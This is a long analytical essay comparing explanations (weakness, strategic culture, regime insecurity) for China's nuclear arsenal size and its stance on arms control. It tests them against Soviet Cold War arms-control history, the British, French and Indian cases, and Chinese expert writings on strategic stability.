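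The beliefs Li describes may all be genuine, but a weak state could have acquired them too. His account is easier to test on its predictions about a stronger China. Li distinguishes arms races for global leadership, in which numbers matter for their own sake, from races in which each side tries to protect itself. China's promise to stay out of arms races covers only the first kind. It could still add missiles if American defences threatened its ability to retaliate, but it should not want to match the American total. Li also says that China prefers to begin disarmament by restricting the use of nuclear weapons. If China kept that preference after catching up, that would be good evidence for a cultural explanation.

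### Lewis on ideology and bureaucracy

Lewis traces the small size of China's arsenal to the early decades of Communist rule. In the Korean War, Chinese leaders faced what they regarded as nuclear coercion and did not give way. They concluded that a country could resist such threats with resolve and, eventually, with nuclear weapons of its own. Maoist ideology held that people and politics decide wars. Lewis reads Mao's remark that the atomic bomb was a paper tiger to mean that the exact balance of nuclear weapons would probably not settle a conflict.

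Soviet and American leaders expressed similar opinions. Lewis quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's remark that "missiles are not cucumbers", because one can't eat them and needs only a certain number to ward off an attack. President Eisenhower said the United States should build a few as a threat, "but not 1,000 or more". Both countries went on to build far more than that. If leaders in all three countries doubted the value of large arsenals, their arsenals may have differed because of the organisations that turned the leaders' opinions into budgets.

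China's nuclear programme nearly lost its funding in 1961. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its technical help, the Great Leap Forward (Mao's disastrous campaign of rapid industrialisation) had thrown the economy into chaos, and military leaders wanted the money for ships, tanks and aircraft. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programmes, argued that work on nuclear weapons and missiles would organise and advance all of Chinese science. The Party's Central Committee sided with him. Lewis thinks this victory shaped the force for decades. Its main advocates were scientists and engineers, who cared more about mastering new designs than producing existing ones in large numbers. The aircraft industry had backed Nie's opponents, which may be why China invested so little in bombers. The military did not begin seriously planning how to use the weapons until the 1980s, and by then its plans had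 to comply with the policy of no first use.

Lewis's account helps explain why China stayed vulnerable for so long, which weakness alone does not. But an arrangement between officials can end when other officials gain influence or a leader overrules them. In 2013, Lewis expected a slightly larger and more modern force that would probably stay off alert. He considered day-to-day alert possible but less likely, and said it would break with the past. The arsenal has since grown much more than he expected, so a satisfactory explanation must also account for what changed in Beijing.

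### From one man's power to a larger arsenal

Tong Zhao's explanation begins with how Xi Jinping has governed since 2012. Zhao says Xi concentrated decisions in his own hands, whereas Deng Xiaoping and his successors had tried to spread power more widely. Xi demands "absolute loyalty" but usually gives only general directions on defence, so officials have to guess the details, and it is safer for them to do more than he wants than to do less. In December 2012 he told commanders of the missile force to build a "powerful" force, a word that earlier leaders had rarely used for it. The commanders took the instruction very seriously.

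People who might have urged caution were losing influence. Senior weapons scientists had once spoken directly to China's leaders, and many had come to favour restraint and arms control, partly through meetings with foreign colleagues. Around 2016 experts held a modest debate about whether China should expand its arsenal, but Zhao says that Xi's personal interest in a stronger force made it irrelevant. Stricter secrecy also kept information from specialists, many of whom learned about China's new missile silos from foreign researchers.

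This makes it harder for leaders to find out when they are wrong. Experts write commentaries attacking other countries' policies and seldom examine China's own. Zhao compares the result with the "zero COVID" policy, which Chinese health experts could not challenge because Xi had endorsed it. When advisers mostly confirm what a leader already believes, the leader becomes more confident and disagreeing becomes even riskier.

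Xi believed that the United States would become more hostile as China caught up. He tightened political control at home, and Western governments criticised the repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Beijing saw this criticism as a pretext for holding China back, and increasingly suspected Washington of wanting to bring down the Party. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its worst international environment since 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Zhao calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Xi's preparations for hostility helped to produce it.

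The last step is the belief that nuclear weapons can help with this political problem. A secure second-strike capability deters a nuclear attack, but it doesn't stop another government from imposing export controls or encouraging dissidents. In Zhao's account, Xi hopes an impressive arsenal will convince Washington that the United States cannot stop China's rise and should accept Communist rule there. Chinese officials call this role "strategic counterbalance". According to a professor at the missile force's command college, Xi told officers in 2012 that nuclear weapons matter in political, diplomatic and military struggles. Zhao thinks it is significant that Xi listed politics first.

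If that is the purpose of the buildup, China has reasons to refuse arms control that are unrelated to surviving an attack. A limit on weapons could stop the expansion before it changed American attitudes. Inspections would give foreigners information that the government keeps from many of its own specialists.

The evidence for some of these steps is hard to check. Xi's remarks on nuclear weapons reach outsiders second-hand, and Zhao relies partly on private conversations with Chinese experts. Some of what he describes could happen without a frightened ruling party. Mao, Deng and their successors all connected nuclear weapons with China's international standing, and the leaders of a rising democracy might also expect the strongest power to resist them. The parts that depend most on the regime are the fear that Washington wants to overthrow it and the pressure on experts to agree with the leader.

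The Party also believed that its survival was at stake in 1989, but China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed the test ban in 1996 and did not rapidly expand its arsenal. Fear for the regime therefore cannot be a full explanation by itself. Zhao could reply that Deng had told officials to put economic growth ahead of military strength, and that scientists who favoured restraint still had influence. That is a fair reply, but China was also much poorer in 1989. If fear leads to a buildup only once a country can afford one, power is still part of the explanation.

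### How regime insecurity differs from culture

The practical difference between culture and regime insecurity is how quickly China's position might change. Gray says that if a state can significantly reshape something within a decade, "culture" is probably too grand a word for it. Deng and Xi led the same party and inherited the same classics and memories of foreign invasion, but Deng held back the nuclear programme and Xi accelerated it. A new leader might slow it again, or listen more to arms control experts, within a few years. Gray gives the example of the late 1980s, when a change in Soviet ideology transformed Soviet foreign policy without any comparable change in American military power.

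The distinction is less clear for attitudes that belong to the Party as a whole. Johnston counts the Leninist fear of contamination as part of one Chinese strategic culture. A chapter on China published by the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR, 2016) argues that the Party inherited from the imperial tradition a tendency to stress its own virtue and its opponents' depravity. If every Communist leadership in Beijing shares these attitudes, they may last as long as the Party rules and be very hard to distinguish from culture. But Soviet leaders were also Leninists, and they signed arms control treaties.

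### What each explanation predicts

Several motives may shape China's nuclear policy at once. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024), an American research group, considers four explanations for the policy, including the pursuit of great-power status, and finds that each accounts for at least part of it. The explanations are therefore easiest to compare where they lead to different predictions about a stronger China.

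The table covers two cases. In the first, China can reliably retaliate with a smaller arsenal than that of the United States. In the second, it also has as many warheads as the United States. The "weakness" column assumes at first that secure retaliation is the kind of parity China wants. The "culture" column follows Li's account rather than Johnston's, and the "regime insecurity" column assumes that the present leadership style and poor relations with Washington continue.

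As long as China has fewer warheads, a refusal to publish its total would be more informative than a refusal to accept a cap. Equal numbers of warheads would be evidence against Li's account even before negotiations began.

| China's situation and the practice in question | Weakness | Culture | Regime insecurity | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure retaliation: concepts | Leaders adopt the narrow meaning of stability | Leaders keep the broad meaning and still fear lagging | Leaders keep the broad meaning and want political acceptance first | Culture and regime insecurity |
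| Secure retaliation: negotiated limits | China bargains over missiles and American defences | China offers pledges about use but shows little interest in numbers | China refuses limits until Washington accepts Party rule | Culture and regime insecurity, and also weakness if China is waiting for equal numbers |
| Secure retaliation: transparency and inspection | China publishes a total but keeps inspectors away from mobile missiles | China explains its intentions but not its numbers | China shows off weapons but releases no data that others can check | All three on inspectors; culture and regime insecurity on the total |
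| Secure retaliation: force posture | Growth slows and alert levels can stay low | Growth slows, alert levels stay low and research continues | Growth continues for political effect | Weakness and culture, unless China is waiting for equal numbers |
| Equal numbers: concepts | Leaders use the narrow meaning of stability | Leaders still fear lagging wherever the United States is ahead | Leaders still want political acceptance first | Culture and regime insecurity |
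| Equal numbers: negotiated limits | China accepts an equal ceiling | China still prefers limits on use | China refuses, but might sign if relations improved and the treaty recognised it as an equal | Culture and regime insecurity while relations are poor; weakness and regime insecurity if they improve |
| Equal numbers: transparency and inspection | China accepts data exchanges and inspections | China discloses little beyond its intentions | China keeps inspectors out | Culture and regime insecurity |
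| Equal numbers: force posture | Alert levels may come to resemble American and Russian ones | Alert levels stay low | Alert levels may rise if the military wants it and nobody objects | Weakness and regime insecurity |

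## The Soviet Union and other weaker nuclear powers

The Soviet Union is the only country that has caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons. Its history is therefore the best available test of the claim that a weak nuclear power refuses limits and inspections, then accepts them as it grows stronger. But it is only one case, and much more than the balance of power changed between the first Soviet refusal in 1946 and the arrival of American missile inspectors in 1988.

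### Refusals from behind

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, his main change to an earlier draft was to demand "immediate and certain" punishment of violators that no Security Council member could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons outright instead. A UN commission adopted Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. Gromyko could veto the plan itself in the Security Council, and it went no further.

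Weakness explains this refusal well. The Soviet Union would have had to let inspectors into its mines and laboratories and abandon its bomb programme while only the United States had bombs. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have built his bomb anyway. The Soviet counter-proposal would have placed a burden only on the country that already had bombs, much as Beijing's demand that Washington and Moscow cut first places no burden on China now.

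At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea that evening. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, puts much of the blame for the rejection on the unequal value of the information. The Soviet Union already knew where American bases were, but the United States knew little about the Soviet interior. Eisenhower had told the British the day before that he did not think his country would lose anything. If Khrushchev accepted, American planners would learn where to aim their weapons, and if he refused, he would look like an enemy of peace.

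The Soviet Union's small arsenal was only part of the problem. The offer was lopsided because the Soviet government kept so much of the country secret, for political as well as military reasons. An open country with equally few bombs would have had less to lose, because the photographs would mostly have shown what the Americans could already find out.

Weakness explains the dispute over test-ban inspections less well. From 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated a treaty. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The negotiators argued for years about how many visits to allow annually. The figures below come from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and a December 1962 letter from President Kennedy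 to Khrushchev, published by the American Presidency Project.

| Date | American proposal | Soviet proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 | Time |
| November 1961 | no new figure | none | Time |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10, down from 12 to 20 | 2 or 3 | American Presidency Project |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 | Time |

When Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, it complained that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By March 1963 the two delegations were arguing about how many visits the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. In an American diplomatic telegram, *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, Tubby passed on a statement that Dean had offered eight to ten. The Soviet delegation insisted that he had said two to four.

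Kennedy wrote that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty. His science adviser, Wiesner, presumed in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that internal security was a major Soviet concern. Wiesner also noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, in the far east of the country. Kamchatka had military secrets, including a submarine base, but a few visits there would have told an attacker little about missile sites thousands of kilometres away. The difference between three visits and seven seems too small to have determined whether the Soviet Union could retaliate. In the summer of 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned all others, which they could detect from a distance.

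The Soviet Union offered to admit a few inspectors while it was still far behind. It also accepted agreements that did not change the balance of forces. McDonnell describes how, between 1964 and 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union resolved a dispute over nuclear weapons in NATO, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China later joined the same treaty and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Weak nuclear powers evidently accept some agreements, and tend to refuse those that would expose their weakness or make it permanent.

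### A thousand missiles in soft silos

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had fewer than 50 intercontinental missiles. By 1969 it had more than 1,000, according to *Chinese Views of the Changing Nuclear Balance* (Radzinsky 2021). *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses Soviet archival papers to count 1,254 in 1970, excluding the oldest types. The United States had just over 1,000 but was still ahead in bombers and total warheads.

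Even with as many missiles as the United States, the Soviet Union was less able to retaliate after an attack. Podvig finds that most of the new Soviet silos were extremely vulnerable because they could withstand a blast pressure of no more than 30 pounds per square inch, although Radzinsky calls them hardened. A Soviet official interviewed for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) said that American silos of the late 1960s could withstand about ten times that pressure. Another interviewee, a former head of the missile force's technical committee, had once calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, mainly because its command system was so fragile. The missile force's research institute put the figure at 10 per cent.

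Two per cent of the 1970 force would have been about 25 missiles. Soviet planners did not consider that an ample deterrent, although it was one by the standard Li Bin applied to China, which required only a few warheads on American cities. In July 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 or 60 officials, officers and missile designers near Yalta to choose between two new missiles. One carried six warheads but was poorly protected, and the other carried four and was more likely to survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the choice depended on whether the country meant to strike first or second, and that it should be able to strike second. Brezhnev, who hated making such decisions, had both missiles built but adopted Keldysh's requirements. Defence Minister Grechko, who preferred large numbers, left his country house by the back door to avoid signing.

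The Soviet Union began funding a second-strike capability at about the time it caught up with the United States in missiles. It did so because a scientist had influence with the Soviet leader, and because the country could by then afford hundreds of stronger silos.

### From Glassboro to the 1972 treaties

American officials held that missile defences were dangerous because the other side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this argument in London in February 1967, two years before the Yalta meeting. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he told British ministers that he fully understood the argument, but asked what sort of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that a country that built defences and did not develop its offensive weapons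 was concerned with defending itself. He also expected that any money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons.

In June 1967 Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States put the case for limiting missile defences to Soviet leaders. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, the American record, reports that Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the arms race and said he would agree to discuss offence and defence together. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that this was what he was proposing. Two days later Kosygin said he saw no real prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East was unsettled.

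This sounds like a different philosophy of security, and much like the Chinese position that good political relations must come first. It also suited the weaker side. In 1967 the United States was well ahead in offensive weapons, while the Soviet Union was doing more work on defences. Banning only defences would have preserved the American lead and stopped the one competition in which Moscow was ahead.

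In May 1972 Brezhnev and President Nixon signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side would use its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Neither side admitted inspectors. The Vietnam War was still going on, and Nixon had mined the harbour of North Vietnam's main port only weeks earlier, but Moscow set aside Kosygin's political condition once there was a deal it wanted.

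McNamara had offered to limit both offence and defence in 1967, but Moscow agreed only after it had as many missiles as the United States. This timing is the best evidence in the Soviet record for the power-asymmetry explanation. The treaty also suited a country worried about American technology. In *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of notes for defending the agreements, American officials admitted that Congress would never have paid for the full American missile defence system. They were pleased that the freeze interrupted Soviet programmes while leaving the United States free to put several warheads on each missile.

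Other things had changed besides Soviet strength. The two sides could now count each other's silos by satellite, so the dispute over inspectors no longer prevented an agreement. West Germany had accepted its eastern borders in a treaty with Moscow in 1970, and the four occupying powers had reached an agreement on Berlin in 1971. Soviet experts had also been changing their minds about missile defence. After Glassboro, a Soviet diplomat told an American official that his government had debated the subject at length, according to a record at the National Security Archive. Keldysh, on whom Brezhnev relied for advice, opposed spending heavily on missile defence. Parity may have been necessary for the 1972 agreements, but because it coincided with these other changes, nobody can show that it was sufficient.

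The agreements did not end the competition either. According to Podvig's figures, the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles levelled off at about 1,400 for the rest of the Cold War. By 1979, however, almost 500 of them carried multiple warheads, more than 3,000 in all. The American land-based missile force had about 2,200 warheads at the time.

### Did Moscow accept mutual vulnerability?

Americans argued bitterly over those warheads, because it was hard to see why Soviet leaders wanted so many accurate weapons if they accepted mutual vulnerability. In 1976 the director of the CIA let a panel of outside experts, Team B, examine the agency's evidence. Its chairman, the Harvard historian of Russia Richard Pipes, argued in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" (1977) that Soviet generals still regarded war as an instrument of policy and did not believe that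 a nuclear war would be "mutual suicide". Their country had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and in Pipes's view they believed that the better-prepared side could win a nuclear war too.

Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, replied in 1978 that Soviet political and military leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. In his account, they considered the balance basically stable and the best way to prevent war, and the political leadership had stopped seeking superiority. On this reading, the two countries agreed in the ABM Treaty not to defend themselves because each accepted that the other could retaliate.

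The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* takes a position between them. According to the paper, Soviet strategists aimed to survive a nuclear war and defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, and they expected that preparing to do so would help prevent war. This resembles Snyder's argument that Soviet leaders had their own approach to strategy, and they could have held this view while fearing nuclear war as much as anyone.

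Hines points out a weakness in Garthoff's evidence on vulnerability, which came mostly from open publications and from conversations with Soviet diplomats, whose job was to make a good impression. According to a sceptical reading published by the Hoover Institution, Moscow went to great lengths after Glassboro to convince Americans that it shared their terms. The same doubt applies to any foreign expert who talks fluently about strategic stability at a conference.

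Pipes and his colleagues had worse trouble with their evidence, at least on weapons. Whether a missile can destroy a silo depends heavily on its accuracy. If r is the distance at which an explosion destroys the silo, and c is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land, then:

chance that a silo survives one warhead = ½ raised to the power (r/c)²

If r is 322 metres and c is 250 metres, a silo has about a 10 per cent chance of surviving two warheads. If c is instead 375 metres, the chance is about 36 per cent. An attack on 1,000 American silos would then leave about 360 standing instead of 100, even if every warhead worked.

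After Team B, American intelligence credited the improved Soviet missiles that began test flights in 1977 with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet test results that Podvig found show 350 to 400 metres. He calculates that the Soviet ability to destroy American silos barely reached in 1991 the level that American intelligence thought it had reached a decade earlier. Team B was wrong about what the missiles could do, which weakens its argument about what they were for but doesn't refute it, because the Soviet government may have wanted more accurate missiles than its engineers could build.

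The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as one does. That warning was reasonable, but the panel arguably made the opposite mistake, which Johnston calls "maximum difference imaging".

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

From 1990, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Hines went to Moscow to interview the people who had planned its nuclear forces. He was a former American army officer who had spent years analysing the Soviet military for the US government. The Pentagon paid for the study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, which he wrote with two colleagues in 1995 and also turned into a doctoral thesis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the Pentagon version in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

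The thesis reproduces interviews with 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts. Two of them, the General Staff officer Andriian Danilevich and the military analyst Vitalii Tsygichko, account for 13 of the 40 interview records, so their opinions have a large influence on the record. None of the 22 had sat in the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, and Brezhnev and his two long-serving defence ministers were already dead. Hines acknowledged that his subjects' memories could be selective or self-serving and that he had no access to the relevant archives. He compared their accounts with one another and with lectures from the Soviet General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied out as a student there in the 1970s.

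They described leaders who were afraid of nuclear war. At an exercise in 1972, briefers told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. They then asked him to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich remembered Brezhnev turning pale and asking Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?" By 1981, Danilevich said, the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations. Pipes was wrong on this point, and Burr and Savranskaya quote him to show it.

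But the interviews don't support Garthoff either. Soviet strategists recognised that each side could retaliate, but Danilevich said they had never considered vulnerability desirable. They thought the balance was unstable because new technology could upset it at any time, and the only stable situation they could imagine was one in which they were ahead. Tsygichko said that after reaching parity the leadership set out to gain superiority, and that parity became official doctrine only after 1985. Almost everyone Hines interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. American war plans did include an option for pre-emptive attack, as Burr and Savranskaya note, so American practice also departed from the textbook idea of stability.

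Several of the men Hines interviewed blamed the size of the arsenal on the arms industry. Hines heard of a factory director who asked Dmitri Ustinov, then defence minister, to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took the missiles. Many of the interviewees were officers who had lost budget battles to the industrialists, so they had reasons to tell such stories. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not persuaded that industry decided how many weapons to build. If industry had even some influence on that decision, the balance of power explains less of the Soviet build-up than the missile totals suggest, and a treaty partner could keep building after parity for reasons unrelated to its rival.

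These interviews are the best available evidence of what Soviet planners believed. Soviet leaders knew that they could not escape retaliation, and they signed a treaty that took this for granted, but they did not come to think that it was good for both sides to remain vulnerable. Pipes and Garthoff did not distinguish between these two beliefs. Parity led to negotiated limits even though the two sides still did not agree on concepts.

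### Inspectors at the factory gate

For well over a decade after 1972, the Soviet Union continued to refuse to let foreign inspectors visit its nuclear forces. This changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In 1986 his government let American scientists install seismometers near its main nuclear test site. That September, in Stockholm, it accepted mandatory inspections of military exercises in Europe. The Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished a class of missiles and sent inspectors to each side's bases. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals.

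If parity in missile numbers had led the Soviet Union to accept inspectors, it should have done so in the 1970s. Podvig's papers show that it had 1,398 intercontinental missiles in both 1980 and 1988, yet it reversed its policy on inspection between those years. A defender of the power-asymmetry explanation can answer that the Soviet Union needed a secure ability to retaliate, not equal numbers, and gained it only in the mid-1980s. This answer has some merit, because the Soviet Union had 99 road-mobile Topol missiles in 1985 and 149 in 1987, and they were far harder to destroy than missiles in silos.

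Secrecy matters most for mobile missiles, though, and Gorbachev let Americans monitor the gates of the Votkinsk factory, which assembled the mobile Topol, just as he was deploying it. A government guided only by the vulnerability of its missiles would have opened up sooner, when nearly all of them were in silos that satellites could already see, or waited until it had more mobile missiles.

Economic weakness probably mattered, since the Soviet economy was stagnating and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. But under the power-asymmetry explanation, a state should become more open as it grows stronger, and the Soviet Union became more open while in relative decline. Brezhnev had faced many of the same economic problems and did not admit inspectors.

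A change of leader and ideas fits the dates better. Gorbachev was loosening censorship at home and did not share his predecessors' belief that foreign inspectors were mostly spies. If political secrecy had kept inspectors out, as the test-ban quarrel suggests, we would expect a leader who cared less about secrecy to let them in. Parity may still have made this easier, since Gorbachev could reveal a great deal without fearing that the United States could disarm him. Once Moscow agreed to far-reaching inspections, American officials scaled back their demand for visits to any site at any time, because they did not want Soviet inspectors wandering around American factories.

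The Soviet case is a reason to consider arms limits and inspections separately for China. Within a few years of reaching nuclear parity, the Soviet Union accepted limits that satellites could verify, but it did not accept inspectors until a different kind of leader, Gorbachev, took power. Regime insecurity explains that delay better than weakness does. Strategic culture also explains it poorly, unless Soviet culture changed in about two years. The Soviet Union collapsed four years after the INF Treaty, so its example is unlikely to persuade China's Communist Party to be more open.

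### Britain, France and India

No weaker nuclear power except the Soviet Union has caught up with the United States or Russia, so the cases of Britain, France and India can't tell us how parity affects a country's willingness to accept limits on its nuclear weapons. They do clearly show that a country can refuse such limits without having an unusual strategic culture or an insecure ruling party.

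Britain and France have accepted no treaty limits on the size of their nuclear arsenals. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French missiles in its negotiations with the United States over missiles in Europe, but Britain and France refused. At the United Nations in 1983, President François Mitterrand said that France would consider joining nuclear reductions only on three conditions, most of which Chinese officials could also have endorsed: a narrower gap between the superpowers' arsenals and France's, an end to the competition in missile and anti-submarine defences, and a better balance of conventional forces.

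Britain and France have both cut their nuclear forces unilaterally and announced ceilings, which China has not done. In 2021, however, Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many it had available for use, so a democracy can also decide that ambiguity suits a small arsenal. Neither country objects to inspection in principle, since both joined the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under which foreign officers counted their tanks.

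India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and does not publish its warhead total. Like China, it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Its arsenal is roughly the same size as Pakistan's, which should make limits between the two countries possible according to the power-asymmetry explanation. They exchange lists of nuclear sites every January so that neither attacks them, and they warn each other of ballistic missile tests. But India has never agreed with Pakistan on a ceiling for their arsenals, largely because it is also arming against China.

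Refusing numerical limits is therefore ordinary behaviour for a country with a small arsenal. British planners worked alongside American ones in NATO for decades and shared most of their vocabulary, yet Britain stayed out of the treaties. So China's refusal is not evidence that Chinese strategists think differently from Western ones, though Britain's example doesn't show that they think alike either. A government may decline a treaty for the same military reason whether it fully accepts mutual vulnerability or has never heard of the idea.

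The comparison also makes China's position look a little better than it is. Britain and France are American allies, and American weapons help to protect them, so they could benefit from the Soviet–American treaties without joining. Their arsenals are also much smaller today than China's, and neither country has recently doubled its own, as China has. Their refusal to accept limits is less alarming because they have settled on the forces they want.

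### Where the comparison with China breaks down

When Brezhnev signed SALT I, the United States was the only rival with an arsenal comparable to his. British, French and Chinese weapons worried him, and in London Kosygin had brought up the sacrifices China was making to build its own, but all three arsenals were tiny beside the Soviet one. China now has to consider the United States, Russia and India, and the United States has to consider both Russia and China. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,000 warheads, the United States would face 2,000 held by two governments it regards as adversaries. An equal ceiling was an obvious compromise between two countries, but among three it gives each a reason to complain of being outnumbered.

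Europe was also more settled in 1972 than East Asia is now. Radzinsky observes that the Soviet Union of the 1970s largely accepted the political status quo in Europe. Moscow already had the borders it cared about, and the treaties of 1970 and 1971 had just confirmed them. China has never accepted Taiwan's separate government, and the United States might fight to defend the island. A nuclear agreement that made both sides feel safer could make a conventional war over Taiwan seem less dangerous, which is one reason American officials hesitate to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. The Soviet case gives little guidance on this risk, because by the time of the treaties Moscow and Washington had stopped trying to push each other out of Berlin.

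Radzinsky's other contrast is that Soviet leaders valued numerical parity for its own sake, though Hines's witnesses remembered wanting to be ahead. Still, the United States could offer equal numbers, and Brezhnev could present them at home as proof that his country had become a superpower. Chinese specialists mostly say that China does not want to match the American total. If they are right about their leaders, Washington cannot secure China's agreement with the kind of recognition that helped to win over Moscow, and the two sides would need some other measure of equality to write into a treaty.

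## What Chinese writings and experts say

Chinese specialists have published a great deal about nuclear stability, much of it familiar to an American reader. They write about second strikes and mutual vulnerability, often citing American authors, and many complain that Washington has abandoned these ideas. China's leaders use the term "strategic stability" more broadly, and outsiders can only guess which specialists, if any, the leaders listen to.

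### Four dozen texts

The study by Kaufman and Waidelich, which the American research organisation CNA produced under a US government contract, draws on about four dozen Chinese-language publications. These include defence white papers, a military textbook called *Science of Military Strategy*, and journal articles by army researchers, civilian professors and recent doctoral students. Kaufman and Waidelich wanted to cover the range of opinion and did not claim a representative sample. Where they could, they chose writers in a position to know or influence official views.

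These writers borrowed heavily from American Cold War theory. Luo Xi, of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, writes that arms-race stability is high when one country can add weapons without pushing its rival to do the same. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, add that arms programmes should be "limited and transparent" and should not aim at superiority. China would seem to fall short on transparency, since it has never published its warhead total. Zou and Liu answer that China should make its strength and resolve unmistakable but keep production, deployment and technical details secret, which would still leave foreign inspectors unable to check its arsenal.

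These writers class China as a "medium" nuclear power alongside Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and only the United States and Russia as "great" ones. Kaufman and Waidelich infer that "medium" means hundreds of warheads and "great" means thousands. The Chinese writers think asymmetric strategic stability between a great and a medium power lasts only if the great power does not interfere with the medium power's deterrent.

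Chinese writers have complained longest about American missile defence, but they also object to accurate conventional missiles, and to cyber and space weapons that could disable China's command systems. If the United States could destroy China's nuclear missiles with conventional weapons, it could disarm China without using nuclear weapons. China has promised to use its nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, so it would have to break its promise or lose the missiles. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned in 2021 that a weaker country in this position might have to adopt a strategy of using nuclear weapons first.

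Hu Gaochen of Tsinghua University thinks defences around a capital, command centres or missile sites improve stability because they help a country retaliate, while those that protect a whole country weaken its opponent's deterrent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 made much the same distinction by allowing each side one site to protect its capital and another to protect missile silos.

Many Chinese specialists had thus come to agree with Western ones on concepts while China was still far behind in weapons, so they evidently did not need parity first. But asymmetric stability also suits the weaker side, since it would require the United States to give up defences and counterforce weapons, and China mainly to accept having fewer warheads.

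China's own missile defences are a better guide to how firmly it holds the doctrine. Luo lists four Chinese interceptor tests between 2010 and 2018, and China had carried out two more by June 2022. A few of the writers recommend such defences to restore the balance, because they would help Chinese missiles survive an American attack. That might be acceptable under Hu's distinction, but an interceptor that hits missiles in mid-flight can protect cities as well as silos.

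### Two schools and the leaders

In his essay for Brookings, Li Bin divides Chinese specialists on strategic stability into two schools. The holistic school defines strategic stability as the overall stability of relations between countries, in which nuclear weapons are only one factor. Li cites Men Honghua, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, as its representative, and says the school has wide influence among scholars of international relations and people who carry out foreign policy. The reductionist school uses the narrow Western definition. Li puts himself in this school, along with other technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin, an army colonel. He concedes that its academic influence is narrower, though its members do much of the research on nuclear strategy and often attend meetings with Americans.

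The broad meaning is the older one in China. Zhao (2018), in *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability*, says that Chinese experts increasingly used the term to mean mutual vulnerability after Western writing on deterrence reached them in recent decades. If foreign writing could change how these specialists defined the problem, their culture can't have been much of an obstacle. Li, who has made one of the fullest cases for a distinct Chinese outlook, himself defines stability in the Western way. But the schools overlap, since Li and Zhao found in 2016 that Chinese experts considered both political and technical factors when they judged stability.

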